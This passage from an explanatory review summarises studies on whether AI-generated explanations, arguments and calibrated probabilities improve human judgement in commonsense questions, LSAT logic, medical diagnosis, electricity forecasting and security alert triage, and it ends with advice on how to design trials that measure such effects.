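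Showing readers arguments for and against an answer can make explanations less one-sided. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how such arguments affect judgements about everyday situations, which people can make without help. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o generated one argument that a bedroom was a plausible answer because it is private and quiet, and another that it was implausible because many people share their homes.

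The researchers took 100 questions from two datasets, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and used one correct and one wrong answer to each. People rated each answer from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely") after reading an argument for it, an argument against it, or both. The researchers collected 3,000 of these ratings and compared them with ratings from an earlier study without arguments:

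| Arguments shown | Social: correct | Social: wrong | General: correct | General: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

An argument for a wrong answer made it seem more plausible, but an argument for a correct answer made it seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people who read an argument that something obvious is "plausible" may infer that it is only plausible. Because the baseline came from a separate study, ratings might also have drifted towards the middle of the scale for other reasons. Such drift can't be the whole explanation, because arguments against wrong answers further lowered ratings that were already low.

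Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between participants' ratings of correct and wrong answers. Without arguments, the gap was 1.77 points for social questions and 1.94 for general ones. With arguments both for and against an answer, it was 0.97 and 1.46. Herrewijnen and colleagues' idea of giving doctors arguments for and against each diagnosis may therefore make a good option look worse than it is, even if the arguments are balanced. However, participants rated one answer at a time, and a doctor comparing several diagnoses might be less affected.

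The arguments also contained no new evidence. They pointed out circumstances that would matter if true, but readers could not check whether they were.

### When explanations help

Cohen and colleagues found one task on which explanations clearly improved accuracy and another on which they did not. They began with visual puzzles in which a person chooses which of eight images completes a grid of shapes. Each of 27 students answered first without help, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% with the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 without help and 3.61 with the answer, then rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

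One hundred students then attempted ten puzzles each, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and those with AI got 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant difference between kinds of support. Students who read explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the AI's estimated probability for each option corrected 37.5%. This gap is large but not statistically significant (p = 0.055 across all the AI groups).

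The pattern changed when another 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 again gave six right answers and four wrong ones. All figures are percentages:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
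| Expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| ChatGPT-5's probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did better on both kinds of answer and scored above the AI's own 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The recovery result is less secure than the accuracy result because it depends on just four questions, and because the paper reports identical test statistics for both, which may be a copying error.

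Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than visual puzzles, where a reader has to translate the words back into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT because ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers probabilities close to 100%. But the two experiments used different tasks, models and explanations, so they can't show which of these differences mattered.

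The reader's knowledge seems to matter too. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was right, explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the AI's answer alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and 14.6% without them. Laypeople also tended to become more confident whether or not the AI was right.

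Physicians were harder to mislead. AI advice improved their accuracy by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% without, a difference that was not significant. But the explanations made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. This could be valuable in a clinic, since a doctor who is rightly unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

Some medical knowledge may not be enough to protect people from misleading explanations. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnoses from 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. At that rate, explanations improve average accuracy unless the loss on wrong cases exceeds 0.73 × 6.3 / 0.27, or about 17 points. If the AI were right less often, perhaps because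 its patients were unusual, a smaller loss would cancel the gain.

The most likely common factor is whether readers can check an explanation against evidence. An LSAT question includes the passage that the argument is about, so a reader can look for the flaw. When an explanation says that a lesion has an irregular border, a layperson can at best look at the border, while a physician also knows what it might mean. Marusich and colleagues' participants could confirm that a student studied for five hours a week, but not that this was enough to pass. Evaluators at MIT Solve could have gone back to the submissions, but they were screening quickly, and Lane and Boussioux attribute their reliance partly to mental load. This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing different studies. Sun notes that surprisingly little research has directly examined how people seek evidence when deciding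 whether to rely on AI.

Sun also cites earlier work suggesting that pointing out inconsistencies in an AI's output can reduce overreliance. Training for coherence could therefore increase overreliance if it removes contradictions from a rationale without correcting the decision, as could happen with the gasping infant.

### Accurate explanations of bad predictions

A faithful explanation can still mislead a reader who sees nothing else. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use from its use in earlier weeks, the time of year and public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote fluent explanations from calculations of how much each factor influenced the forecast. The same two models then acted as the readers, so the 2,730 judgements are only suggestive evidence of how people would respond.

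In a study by Lukassen and colleagues, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of five tasks, such as estimating the size of a forecast's error or predicting how the forecast would change with different inputs. In one task, the researchers replaced some explanations with ones written for a different week. Readers classified 45.0% of errors correctly with no explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one. Their average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5, respectively. The researchers conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content, but the increases were small, and the one for mismatched explanations narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

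The clearest result came from corrupted data. The researchers lowered the recorded electricity use in cold seasons and raised it in warm ones, which made the forecasts unreliable. Readers flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without explanations, but only 15% with them. The explanations correctly described which inputs had produced each forecast, but presented the corrupted inputs as sensible.

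The invoice model could fail in the same way. If a scanning error turned €900 into €9,000, "I flagged this because the amount exceeds the cap" would faithfully explain a wrong decision. To find the mistake, an analyst would need to look at the original invoice, since a more faithful or more coherent rationale would not reveal it.

### Tying confidence to the cost of a mistake

A model can give probabilities instead of written reasons, but readers have to know how to act on them. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) addresses this problem for security operations centres, where analysts decide whether to investigate or close alerts about possible attacks. Missing an attack usually does much more harm than investigating a false alarm, so an alert can be worth investigating even if it is probably harmless.

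If *p* is the probability that an alert is a real attack, closing it has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a missed attack. Investigating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Investigating is the better choice when

*p* ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating is 1/11, or about 9%. For an alert with a 20% chance of being an attack, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 from closing it and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from investigating it. An analyst who saw only "20% confidence" might well close it.

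Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a display that first corrects the detector's probabilities so that about 20% of alerts marked "20%" are real attacks. It then shows the corrected probability, a label for how uncertain the case is, and a recommendation based on the threshold. They treat written explanations as extra context because they think an explanation can be easy to interpret without leading the reader to trust it the right amount.

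They have tested the decision rules but not the display. The test used a standard collection of network traffic and two detectors, and simulated analysts who always followed a fixed rule. The results for one detector, a random forest, were:

| Rule for investigating | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Probability of at least 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
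| Corrected probability of at least 9% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The 70% rule is based on the assumption that analysts misread raw confidence scores and act only when the detector seems sure. The paper says such misplaced trust substantially increases missed attacks. Missed attacks did rise with the other detector, from 23,693 to 32,490, but with the random forest they barely changed and the total cost fell slightly.

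Most of the improvement in the last row probably comes from investigating far more alerts. The test doesn't include a rule with the same 9% threshold and uncorrected probabilities, so it can't show how much the correction contributed. The proposal also has a safety rule that sends uncertain alerts, those with probabilities between 45% and 55%, for investigation. The rule had no effect because analysts would already investigate all of those alerts with a 9% threshold.

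The biggest unknown is whether real analysts would follow the recommendations after a long day of false alarms. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would sort the same alerts using a basic display, raw confidence scores and the proposed display, but they have left it for future work.

### What an analyst should ask to see measured

An analyst whose company is considering a system that explains its recommendations should ask for a trial with people who do the job the system would support, because laypeople and physicians responded so differently to the same kind of advice. The trial should include a group that sees recommendations without rationales. Otherwise, the company may credit the rationales with an improvement that came from the recommendations, as could have happened in the MIT Solve experiment.

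Cohen and colleagues recommend reporting responses to correct and incorrect advice separately, so the trial needs enough cases of incorrect advice. With 100 such cases, the standard error of a recovery rate near 50% is about 5 percentage points. If the system is right 95% of the time, finding 100 would take about 2,000 ordinary cases, so the organisers may have to add some deliberately. Lukassen and colleagues' results suggest that some of the added cases should have corrupted or unusual inputs.

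The report should also compare people's confidence with their accuracy and, as in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, show how long they take to decide. For an overall score, it should weight each type of mistake by how serious it is, as Chowdhury and Tanvir do.

Neither Marusich and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues tested whether the explanations they showed people were faithful. An analyst should therefore also ask for cases where a counterfactual test has exposed a hidden cause of the model's decision, such as the supplier's country. The trial could then measure how often people who read the rationale still overrule the model.
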